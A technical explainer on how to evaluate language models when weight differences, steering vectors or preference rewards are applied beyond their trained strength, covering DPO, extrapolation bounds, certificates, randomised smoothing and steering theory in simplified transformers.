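# Evaluating AI models pushed beyond the settings they were trained or tuned at

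## What it means to push a model past its fitted range

Developers usually adjust a language model after its initial training so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests or writes in a particular manner. Several of their methods learn a change from data and let the developer choose how much of it to apply, whether half, all, or more than any data supported. Applying more than the data supported is called extrapolation, and anyone evaluating the result needs to work out how much they can still infer about the model's behaviour from the training data.

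A simple case is Tulu-2-dpo-70b, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between better and worse ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) subtracted the model's weights before the comparison stage from its weights after it, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the earlier weights, with no further training. The model's length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 25.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 65.8 to 70.0. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.6 to 59.4.

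Zheng and colleagues tried five values from 1.1 to 1.5 on this model and chose 1.5 because it had the highest average score from a separate scoring model. Since 1.5 was the largest of the five, their search does not show where the improvement would have stopped.

### Where the change comes from

A language model consists of a large fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Along the way, each layer computes activations, which are vectors of numbers that depend on the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, whereas steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs.

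Initial training on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 and then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token training to prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model to answer and stop.

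Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each response a single score r. The fit makes the probability that an annotator picks response 1 over response 2 equal to σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only differences between scores matter here, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

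average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and large when the model in training often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The score r is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people actually want.

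Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the Tulu model, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective's exact solution is π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. The developer can therefore substitute this log-ratio for r in the preference formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The log-ratio is the model's implicit reward, so, as Lambert points out, DPO still learns a reward model, although it is easy to think it trains only the policy.

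### One coefficient for several methods

Papers write the strength of a change as α, λ or m, not all with the same zero point. Here, the coefficient c is the number of times a developer applies the learned change. At c = 0 the model is the starting model, at c = 1 it has the change as learned, and above 1 it is extrapolated. The following conversions cover the common cases, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after training, h is an activation and v is a steering vector of length ‖v‖.

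| Strength as published | c |
|---|---|
| θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) | 1 + α |
| θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) | λ |
| h + αv, with v as computed | α |
| h + αv/‖v‖, with v scaled to length 1 | α/‖v‖ |
| h + αmv/‖v‖, with v scaled to length m | αm/‖v‖ |
| KL penalty lowered from β to β′ | β/β′ |

For a weight difference, c = 0 and c = 1 are trained checkpoints, but the settings between them are as untrained as the settings beyond them. In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its coding version score 63.4% and 68.8% on the programming benchmark MBPP, but the score at c = 0.4 is 18.2%. A shorter fine-tuning run on another model, SmolLM2, showed no such dip. The fitted range of a weight difference (the settings at which data constrained the model) is therefore strictly two points, and good behaviour between them is an empirical finding about particular pairs of checkpoints. Negative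 values of c also extrapolate when both endpoints come from further training of a common ancestor, as in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026).

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that do not, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts the second mean from the first to get v = μ₊ − μ₋. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add αv to the activations, so their α is the same as c. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, draw a line through the two means and put the negative mean at −1 and the positive mean at +1. Adding v once (c = 1) moves any activation two units along this line, which takes the negative mean exactly to the positive mean.

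In practice people go much further. Hundia and colleagues try strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and at 10 the average negative activation lands at +19. In their illustration of the method, each group of activations has a standard deviation of 0.65 on this scale, which would put the steered activation almost 28 standard deviations past the positive mean. Even c = 1 moves negative activations to the positive mean only on average. An activation already at +1 moves to +3, so a steered model can leave the region its data covered even at this strength.

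Many researchers rescale the vector, so the strength no longer shows how far the activation moves relative to the distance between the means. *Selective Steering* (2026) divides the difference of means by its own length, which keeps the direction but discards that distance. It then rotates activations instead of adding to them. When a researcher does add a vector of length 1, a strength of 1 moves the activation one unit, however far apart the means are. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) gives the vectors for seven behaviours a common length within each layer, which makes the behaviours comparable at that layer. The typical size of activations changes with depth and between models, so Raj also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length. Readers cannot convert a published strength of 8 to c without knowing the vector's length.

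Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, show why one coefficient can scale changes to both weights and activations. A linear layer computes Wh + b from its input h. Weight edits of the kind they study replace this with (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb), and a steering vector is the special case in which only b changes. In both cases, their multiplier m is the coefficient c. However, a change in W adds an amount that depends on the input, while a fixed steering vector adds the same amount each time. A model also has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so doubling c doubles the change to the weights but not necessarily the change in the output. Two methods at c = 2 therefore each apply twice what they learned, but the sizes of their effects may be unrelated.

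In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the setting is the distance travelled from the reference model, rather than a multiplier on a vector. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure this distance as the square root of the KL divergence. In their experiments, a large reward model stands in for the human annotators, and its score, the gold reward, is treated as the truth. Smaller reward models trained on its judgements supply the proxy reward. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. The distance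 is zero at the reference model, but no value is a natural equivalent of a multiplier of 1.

The fitted range in this family is the set of responses that annotators compared. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which those responses come from the reference model and the KL penalty keeps the new model near the region where the reward model had good training data. Further from that region, the reward model still scores every response, even though its training data included no comparisons of similar responses.

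A developer can scale DPO's implicit reward by c by changing the penalty in the solution above from β to β/c. The new model's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)ᶜ, where π₁ is the model as trained. Setting c = 0 gives the reference model, c = 1 gives π₁, and c = 2 doubles the weight of the implicit reward.

### Three things people call "unsupervised"

Someone who objects that a model is operating without supervision may mean that nobody trained it at that setting, that nobody tested it on that kind of input, or that nobody labelled the behaviour in question. Each of these can be true without the others, and evidence that answers one objection is often irrelevant to the others.

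The Tulu model at c = 1.5 is at a setting it wasn't trained at, regardless of the prompt. But a kind of input that was missing from training can do more damage, even without extrapolation. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to navigate city streets from instructions with absolute directions, such as north and east, and was then tested with left and right. With both trained models at c = 1, supervised fine-tuning cut per-step accuracy on that test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%.

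Unlabelled behaviour is harder to notice, because a preference label records only which response was better. In UltraFeedback, which Zheng and colleagues used to train some of their own models, the preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. The labels did not identify length as a reason for the preference, but Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of their models learned it as a shortcut. Extrapolation multiplies everything in the learned change, including anything learned by accident. An off-target effect is a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to alter, as apparently happened with the Tulu model's arithmetic.

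### What running the model can settle

Anyone with the weights of an extrapolated model can load it, send it prompts and read the answers, as with any other model. Zheng and colleagues needed only a single 24-gigabyte graphics card to do this for models of 7 billion parameters. A tester can therefore measure typical behaviour at c = 1.5 directly instead of inferring it from behaviour at 0 and 1. This solves most of the problem for common behaviours that are easy to judge.

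Sampling a model's answers does not help when people need to know how it will behave before they can test it. Hundia and colleagues count 110 steered runs for a full search over 22 layers and five strengths, for one behaviour in one model. A company that lets customers set the strength themselves cannot try every combination in advance. Sampling is also weak on rare failures, because a thousand clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten thousand. Finally, a person, a program or another model has to score the answers, and a judge that works well on ordinary text may not work on the text a heavily steered model produces.

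Even careful testing can miss problems the tester didn't think to check for. Raj chose steering strengths that changed a behaviour as much as possible while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. On both the behaviour and the benchmarks, 37.5% of the settings passed with a limit of one percentage point, and 72.7% passed with a limit of three. Some of the failures reflect the strictness of the test, which required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to clear the limit. But settings that passed the three benchmarks could still damage abilities those benchmarks didn't measure, and the change in behaviour carried over unevenly from multiple-choice questions to free writing.

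### The form of a certificate

A claim about an extrapolated model should therefore state its own limits. A certificate, as the word is used here, has this form:

*Behaviour B fails on at most a share e of inputs drawn from D, at settings S, by judge J, with confidence 1 − d.*

Suppose a company reports, with 95% confidence, that its model gives instructions for making explosives in reply to at most one in 1,000 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic. The model runs at c = 1.5 and temperature 0.7 (the usual control on randomness in sampling), and a named classifier judges the replies. The claim needs all of these details. The company has to name the behaviour because the rate could otherwise refer to something harmless, such as spelling mistakes. It also has to name the classifier, since one that never flags anything would give a rate of zero for any model. *C-SafeGen* (2026),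 a certification method for generated text, includes the classifier in its definition of risk, so its upper bound applies to output that a particular guardrail model would score as unsafe.

Unless the company gives the share of requests that fail, it is saying only that failures are rare, and what counts as rare depends on traffic. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) considers a service with 10 requests a second whose operator can tolerate one bad response a year. That is one in about 315 million requests, so the paper puts the tolerable share at around 10⁻⁹. If one in 1,000 requests failed, the same service could produce 864 bad responses a day.

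Without the confidence level, twenty clean samples would support the sentence as well as twenty thousand. The bound also depends on the level chosen. *BEAVER* (2025) tested a verification tool on 300 prompts per task, and raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lowered its bounds by one or two points. Those are lower bounds on risk, whereas the form above needs an upper bound. For each of five models, the tool found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky. A low figure of this kind would not show that a model is safe, because the method counts undecided prompts as not risky.

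If a company doesn't say where its test requests came from, they could be from an unrelated source, such as a gardening forum. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) offers rigorous bounds for one fixed prompt, which is legitimate but far narrower than a claim about a month of traffic. Even the broader claim no longer applies if users change what they ask, for instance by trying to break the model.

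If the company leaves out the settings, a reader cannot tell whether the tests used c = 1.5 or c = 1, the unmultiplied change. A bound measured at c = 1 applies at c = 1.5 only with a further argument about how the behaviour varies with c.

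## What data inside the range can prove about behaviour outside it

Measuring a model's score at c = 0, 0.5 and 1 does not, on its own, determine the score at c = 2. Adding K · c(c − 0.5)(c − 1) to any curve through the three results gives another curve that fits them equally well, because the added term is zero at all three settings. At c = 2 the two curves differ by 3K, and K can be any number. Testing a fourth setting only adds another factor to the product. Even knowing the exact score at every setting from 0 to 1 would not determine the score at c = 2, because two curves can match up to c = 1 and then smoothly diverge.

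In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) therefore treat extrapolation as impossible without an extra assumption that ties behaviour outside the data to behaviour inside. This matters in practice for neural networks, which can fit functions of almost any shape. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) trained networks of three to nine layers to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings. They trained each network ten times from different random starting points. All of the networks predicted well within that quarter, but those trained by ordinary regression gave widely scattered predictions above it.

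### What an assumption buys and what it costs

In this example, the score is 50 at c = 0 and 60 at c = 1. The table shows which scores are still possible further out under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the score | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any value | any value | any value |
| It never falls as c rises | 60 or more | 60 or more | 60 or more |
| Its slope is at most 15 in size | 45 to 75 | 30 to 90 | 0 to 120 |
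| Its second derivative is at most 4 in size | 66 to 74 | 68 to 92 | 60 to 140 |
| It follows a straight line | 70 | 80 | 100 |

If the score is a percentage, it cannot exceed 100, which narrows some of these ranges. The straight line must then fail somewhere, because it reaches 100 at c = 5.

Monotonicity, the assumption that the score never falls, gives a lower bound on the score but no upper bound. It also assumes away the most important failure here, a score that rises for a while and then drops.

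A slope limit allows both rises and falls, but someone has to supply the limit. In principle, a developer could prove one from the weights. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) whose output provably changes by at most K times any change in the input. They computed K by combining limits for the separate components, so any overestimates in those limits compound. A model with 145 million parameters and K below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let K rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network's largest activation on one batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, far from this worst case, but a limit of 10²⁶⁴ is still useless for forecasting.

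The ranges in the fourth row assume limited curvature. If a curve has a second derivative, the error at c of the straight line through the results at 0 and 1 equals c(c − 1)/2 times the second derivative at some point in the interval that contains 0, 1 and c. If the second derivative is at most 4 in size, the error for c above 1 is at most 2c(c − 1), which gives 70 ± 4 at c = 2, 80 ± 12 at c = 3 and 100 ± 40 at c = 5. Between 0 and 1, the same assumption limits the error much more tightly, to at most 0.5 at c = 0.5.

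Scores from real checkpoints can curve much more than this. For the Qwen2.5 pair in *Task Vector Descent*, a straight line between the two checkpoints predicts 65.6% at c = 0.4, but the actual score was 18.2%. If the score varies smoothly, that miss requires a second derivative of at least 395 somewhere between the endpoints. With 395 as the limit on the second derivative, the forecast at c = 1.5 could be off by up to 148 points.

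Measurement noise adds further uncertainty to the forecast. The straight-line forecast is (1 − c) times the first score plus c times the second. If the two scores have independent errors and the same standard error, the forecast's standard error is √((1 − c)² + c²) times as large. This multiplier is 2.2 at c = 2, 3.6 at c = 3 and 6.4 at c = 5. A percentage score near 50 on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 1 point, so a 95% interval at c = 2 needs a margin of about 4.4 points for noise, on top of the 4 for curvature. Using the same questions at both settings usually reduces the noise, because errors that move together partly cancel. Using more questions also reduces the noise, but not the curvature allowance.

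A small test cannot confirm the curvature limit either. A tester could add a measurement at c = 0.5 and estimate the second derivative as 4 · (first score − 2 · middle score + last score). If each score has a standard error of 1 point, this estimate has a standard error of 9.8, more than twice the limit of 4. Reducing that error to 1 would take about 240,000 questions at each setting, and the estimate would still describe only the curve between 0 and 1.

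Pfister and Bühlmann replace the externally supplied limit with one taken from the data. They assume that derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the range than inside it. If the slope ran between 8 and 12 from c = 0 to c = 1, the first-order version puts the score between 68 and 72 at c = 2 and between 92 and 108 at c = 5. These bounds are narrow because the first-order assumption is strong. It implies that a score that rose throughout the fitted range can never fall beyond it. The second-order version allows a fall but gives wider bounds.

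Forecasts are narrowest when the functional form is known and the data determine its parameters. Scores at two settings determine a straight line but not a quadratic. For example, if the score is 50 at c = 0 and 60 at c = 1, the curve 50 + 10c + K · c(c − 1) fits both scores for every K. The first-order argument for extending a weight difference also assumes a straight line, but only for small steps.

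### When the inputs change

The same difficulty arises when the model stays fixed and its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on one body of data, the source, and applied to another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now serves someone new. Their bound, leaving aside sampling error, is

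target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the classifiers under consideration behave on source and target inputs. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

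A developer can estimate the source error from source labels. Estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled inputs, and researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But λ depends on the target labels, which the developer lacks. Suppose the new user's messages look just like the old ones, so d = 0, and the filter errs on 5% of the old ones. It will err on 5% of the new messages if the new user agrees with the old users about spam, but on 95% if the new user would label every message the opposite way. The unlabelled messages are identical in both cases, and only λ differs.

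Even the part that a developer can estimate becomes unhelpful for large models. The sampling error in d grows with the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each side, the sampling-error term in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is 1.98 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the same problem with classical bounds for language models, which often permit more than 100% error. It instead obtains useful bounds for optimised prompts, which involve far fewer choices than billions of weights.

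The theorem could apply to steering if we treat the layers after the steering point as the fixed classifier and the steered activations as its new inputs. But at high strength, even a linear classifier could separate steered from ordinary activations almost perfectly, which pushes d towards its maximum of 2 and makes the bound at least 100%. Researchers still use the inequality to organise the problem. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, adopts it as a "structural analogy".

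### Reweighting the data already in hand

If each input would get the same label in both settings, a developer can try to reuse the source labels. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by p_target(x)/p_source(x), so that inputs common in the target but scarce in the source count for more. The average of these weighted losses estimates the target error. Every input that can occur in the target must also have some probability in the source, because otherwise there is no source example to weight.

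*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) limits standard importance weighting to cases in which the training data cover everything the test data can contain. For inputs outside that range, its extended method uses validation data from outside. This is a sensible remedy, but it doesn't show how to infer behaviour outside the range from data inside it.

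Importance weighting also fails well before the overlap reaches zero. *Mandoline* (2021) describes how, when only a few source examples fall in the target's region, those examples receive very large weights and the effective sample size shrinks. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie m standard deviations apart, n source examples carry roughly as much information as n/exp(m²) examples drawn directly from the target. Ten thousand source examples are therefore equivalent to about 3,700 target examples at a distance of one standard deviation, 183 at two and one at three. In the illustration by Hundia and colleagues, adding a steering vector once moves an activation about 3.1 standard deviations.

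Language models give every text some probability, so a tester could in principle estimate behaviour at c = 1.5 by sampling answers at c = 1 and weighting each by how much more or less likely it is at c = 1.5. But the weights multiply from token to token. If each token raises the average squared weight by 5%, it grows about 17,000-fold over a 200-token answer, so 17,000 answers provide roughly as much information as one sampled at c = 1.5. The tester must also run the model at c = 1.5 to compute the weights, so it is simpler to sample from it directly at that setting.

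### Letting noise reach past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, extrapolates under the assumption that noise is added to the input before the function g is applied. Ordinary regression assumes Y = g(X) + noise, so each observation gives a noisy value of g at a point inside the data. Engression assumes Y = g(X + noise), so an observation at the edge of the data may give the value of g somewhat beyond the edge.

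To use this information, engression fits the whole distribution of Y at each X instead of only the average of Y. The training loss rewards samples that fall close to the observed values and penalises samples that bunch together too tightly. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, the method recovers g as far out as the largest observed X plus the largest value of the noise. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric and independent of X, and that g is nonlinear and strictly monotone, at least near the edge of the observed range.

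Suppose the data stop at 1, the noise reaches 0.3 and the slope lies between 0 and 15. At 1.5, the possible predictions span 7.5 points under ordinary median regression but only 3 under engression, because engression's uncertainty starts at 1.3. In the air-pollution data, engression predicted well for some distance past the edge of the data before its predictions began to spread. The method loses this advantage if the noise is added after g is applied. Shen and Meinshausen show that, in a quadratic example with data at two values of X, engression then fits a straight line, which is wrong but less erratic than the fit from ordinary regression.

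The assumption is hard to justify for a coefficient. A developer sets c exactly, and much of the variation in scores comes from the choice of questions and from sampling, which act like noise added afterwards. Steering might offer a way to meet the assumption, because prompts start at different positions along the steering direction and those that start further along also end further along. This would help only if the response depended on the final position alone, but prompts with different starting positions usually differ in other ways too.

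### Whether all learning is extrapolation

Some researchers would object that extrapolation is normal. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as predicting at a point inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. In high dimensions, almost all new points fall outside that region. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, or about 11 trillion when d = 100.

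Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. When they kept 10 of the 512 dimensions in a trained image network's internal representations, about 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. When they kept 30, only 1% did. They conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure, since image classifiers still work well.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. A point on a curved line lies outside the convex hull of its neighbours even when it sits between them along the curve. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers to 8 or fewer with almost no loss of accuracy, and in the compressed space most test images fell inside the hull. Closeness to training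 examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends the original definition, on the ground that using a function outside the hull of its data is extrapolation, however short the distance.

The dispute is partly about what "extrapolation" means, and it gives little reason to trust high coefficients. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on a random sample of them estimates accuracy on the rest, whether or not they fall inside the hull. Results at c = 1 don't support a similar estimate for c = 2, because nobody drew settings at random from a range that included 2. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the hull but still on the line, plane or flat space that the data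 span, which describes c above 1. But the hull is a poor guide to which settings work. The Qwen2.5 mixture failed at c = 0.4, inside the hull of its two checkpoints, while the Tulu model improved on several tests at c = 1.5.

### A true certificate for small changes

Randomised smoothing avoids assumptions about the model by changing the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. If the top class wins with probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, the answer provably stays the same for every change to the image of length less than

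R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.58.

The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around an image overlaps heavily with the cloud around a slightly shifted version. Cohen and colleagues find the classifier whose top-class probability would fall fastest under such a shift, and show that even its answer does not change within R. They also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier was correct on 49% of images with a guarantee out to a radius of 0.5, and the figure fell to 12% at a radius of 3. For scale, a change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and it holds with a chosen level of confidence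 because the probabilities are estimated by sampling.

Several recent papers apply the idea to language models, mostly for changes in the input. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces random words with similar ones and certifies a classification against a limited number of word changes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers changes to an image but not to the accompanying text, and reports that a certificate usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives certificates from a model's sparsity and, where they exist, limits on its slope.

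*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the question about c, because it adds the noise to the weights. Its theorem says that if a model with noise of standard deviation σ has an average benchmark score p between 0 and 1, then after any weight change of length D, even the most harmful one, its average score is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the paper established a safety score of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The formula then guarantees a score of 0.5 out to a distance of 0.0038. The paper gives the size of the guaranteed region as 0.01, but at that distance the formula guarantees a score of only 0.02.

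One ordinary fine-tuning run on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, moved the weights a distance of 3.14. Multiplying a weight difference by c multiplies the distance by c, so the guaranteed region ends at about c = 0.003 for this run. Random noise did little damage out to a distance of about 251, which corresponds to c = 80. This does not show that c = 80 would be harmless for the Alpaca run, because Chen and colleagues found that the model lost its abilities sooner along the Alpaca direction than along random ones. They also found that in the worst directions even a very short step destroyed those abilities.

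## Steering vectors at high strength

Steering is easier to analyse than most ways of changing a model, because the learned change is a single vector and the developer chooses only how much of it to add. Researchers have worked out exactly what happens in a simplified model as the strength grows. Experiments on real models agree with much of that theory, but some of the exceptions matter for safety.

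### Building and applying a vector

A steering vector v is usually a model's average activations at one layer on texts that show a behaviour, minus its average activations at that layer on texts that do not. When the model answers a prompt, the researcher's code adds v, multiplied by a strength c, to the activations at that layer, and the later layers use the shifted values.

Researchers collect the texts and activations in different ways. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had another model write 500 texts expressing each concept and averaged the activations over every token in each text. Their comparison group was either 500 texts expressing the opposite concept or 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two answer options and recorded only the activation at the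 token that gives the answer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, used five prompts that encourage a behaviour and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 20 questions, for 200 examples per vector.

The coefficient can also change during an answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes methods that steer only the first few positions, reduce the strength as the answer gets longer, or set it separately for each token. One of these methods measures how much a strong trial intervention would change the next-token probabilities, and steers weakly if the change is small. For such methods, a single published strength may be only the maximum.

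The strength of steering at a given coefficient can also depend on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its steering by the typical length of the activations, which in a 2-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. With the same coefficients, steering was therefore about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

### Why probabilities rise, peak and fall

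Taimeskhanov and colleagues base their theory on a much simplified language model. Its vocabulary is divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and every context contains tokens from a single concept. Token z follows a context from its own concept with probability a(z) and any other context with a lower probability b(z). The model gives each context a vector h, which training can set freely, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for each token. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. The theory assumes that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

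Real contexts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as honesty has no fixed list of words, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. The simplification is useful because the scores are linear in h. Adding cv to h therefore adds c · M(z) to the score of token z, where M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. The steered probability is

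p_c(z) = p₀(z) · exp(c · M(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

This is the formula for scaling DPO's implicit reward by c, with M(z) in place of r/β. Under the assumptions above, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

Differentiating with respect to c gives

change in p_c(z) per unit of c = p_c(z) · (M(z) − average M)

The average depends on c because it uses the steered probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, which raises the average at a rate equal to the variance of M, which cannot be negative. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average, peaks when the average reaches its M, and then declines. Only the tokens with the highest M gain probability at every strength, and those with the lowest M always lose it.

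In the following invented example, the target concept is cruelty and the model has four possible next words.

| c | "cruel" (M = 3) | "harsh" (M = 2) | "cold" (M = 0) | "kind" (M = −1) | Target words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 12% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 1 | 18% | 26% | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 32% | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
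| 5 | 97% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

The probability of "cold" peaks at about c = 0.5, before that of "harsh", and the theory proves that off-target words always peak before target words. But "harsh" also becomes less likely eventually, although it belongs to the target concept. Beyond about c = 2, extra strength mostly replaces one target word with another, until the model can output only "cruel". The peaks also depend on the starting probabilities, which differ between prompts, so no single c is best for every prompt.

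The last column follows an S-curve. If F is the total probability of the target concept, then

change in F per unit of c = F · (1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

F grows slowly when it is near 0 or 1 and fastest in between. The difference in averages is always positive for the target concept, so F never falls. In the example, the log-odds of a target word, log(F/(1 − F)), rise by 2.7 to 3.0 for each unit of c.

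Most other concepts fall to zero probability at extreme strengths. The theorem gives this result for any concept that contains neither a highest-M nor a lowest-M token, although the explanation printed beside it describes a return to the unsteered value. Park and colleagues (2024) had predicted in an earlier theory that steering would leave off-target concepts unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that such changes are easy to miss in sampled text, because a rare word can become several times rarer without anyone noticing.

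### The cost on ordinary text

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next. In the simplified model, the slope of the loss at strength c is the average M at c minus the average M at 0, itself averaged over contexts. The slope is zero at c = 0 and then grows at a rate equal to the variance of M, so for small c

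increase in loss ≈ ½ · c² · (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

If the first row of the table gives the true frequencies of the four words, the loss rises by about 0.003 at c = 0.1 and 0.013 at c = 0.2. At small strengths, doubling c roughly doubles the gain in target words and roughly quadruples the increase in loss. Weak steering can therefore produce more target words while seeming to add almost no loss.

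Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This assumes perfect training, so that the unsteered model is at the minimum of its loss curve. A model short of that minimum could improve slightly with a small amount of steering in the right direction. The quadratic form also holds only near zero steering strength. Further out, the slope in the simplified model approaches a constant (the highest M minus the original average), so the loss eventually grows linearly, while in a real transformer it stops growing.

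### The limit in a real transformer

A transformer carries a running vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own contribution. Before computing anything, a layer normalises the vector it receives. A common form of normalisation is

LN(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

followed by multiplying each of the d coordinates by a learned constant. Doubling h leaves the result unchanged, since only the direction matters.

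Suppose a developer adds cv at some layer. The running vector becomes h + cv, but every later layer sees a normalised version of it, so no later contribution can exceed a fixed size, however large c is. If R(c) is the sum of these contributions, the final scores are

y(c) = LN(h + cv + R(c)) · Wᵀ

Dividing the vector inside the brackets by c leaves the output of LN unchanged and gives v + (h + R(c))/c. The second term shrinks to zero as c grows, because h is fixed and R(c) is bounded. The scores therefore approach LN(v) · Wᵀ. The prompt affects only h and R(c), so its influence on the output disappears at extreme strengths.

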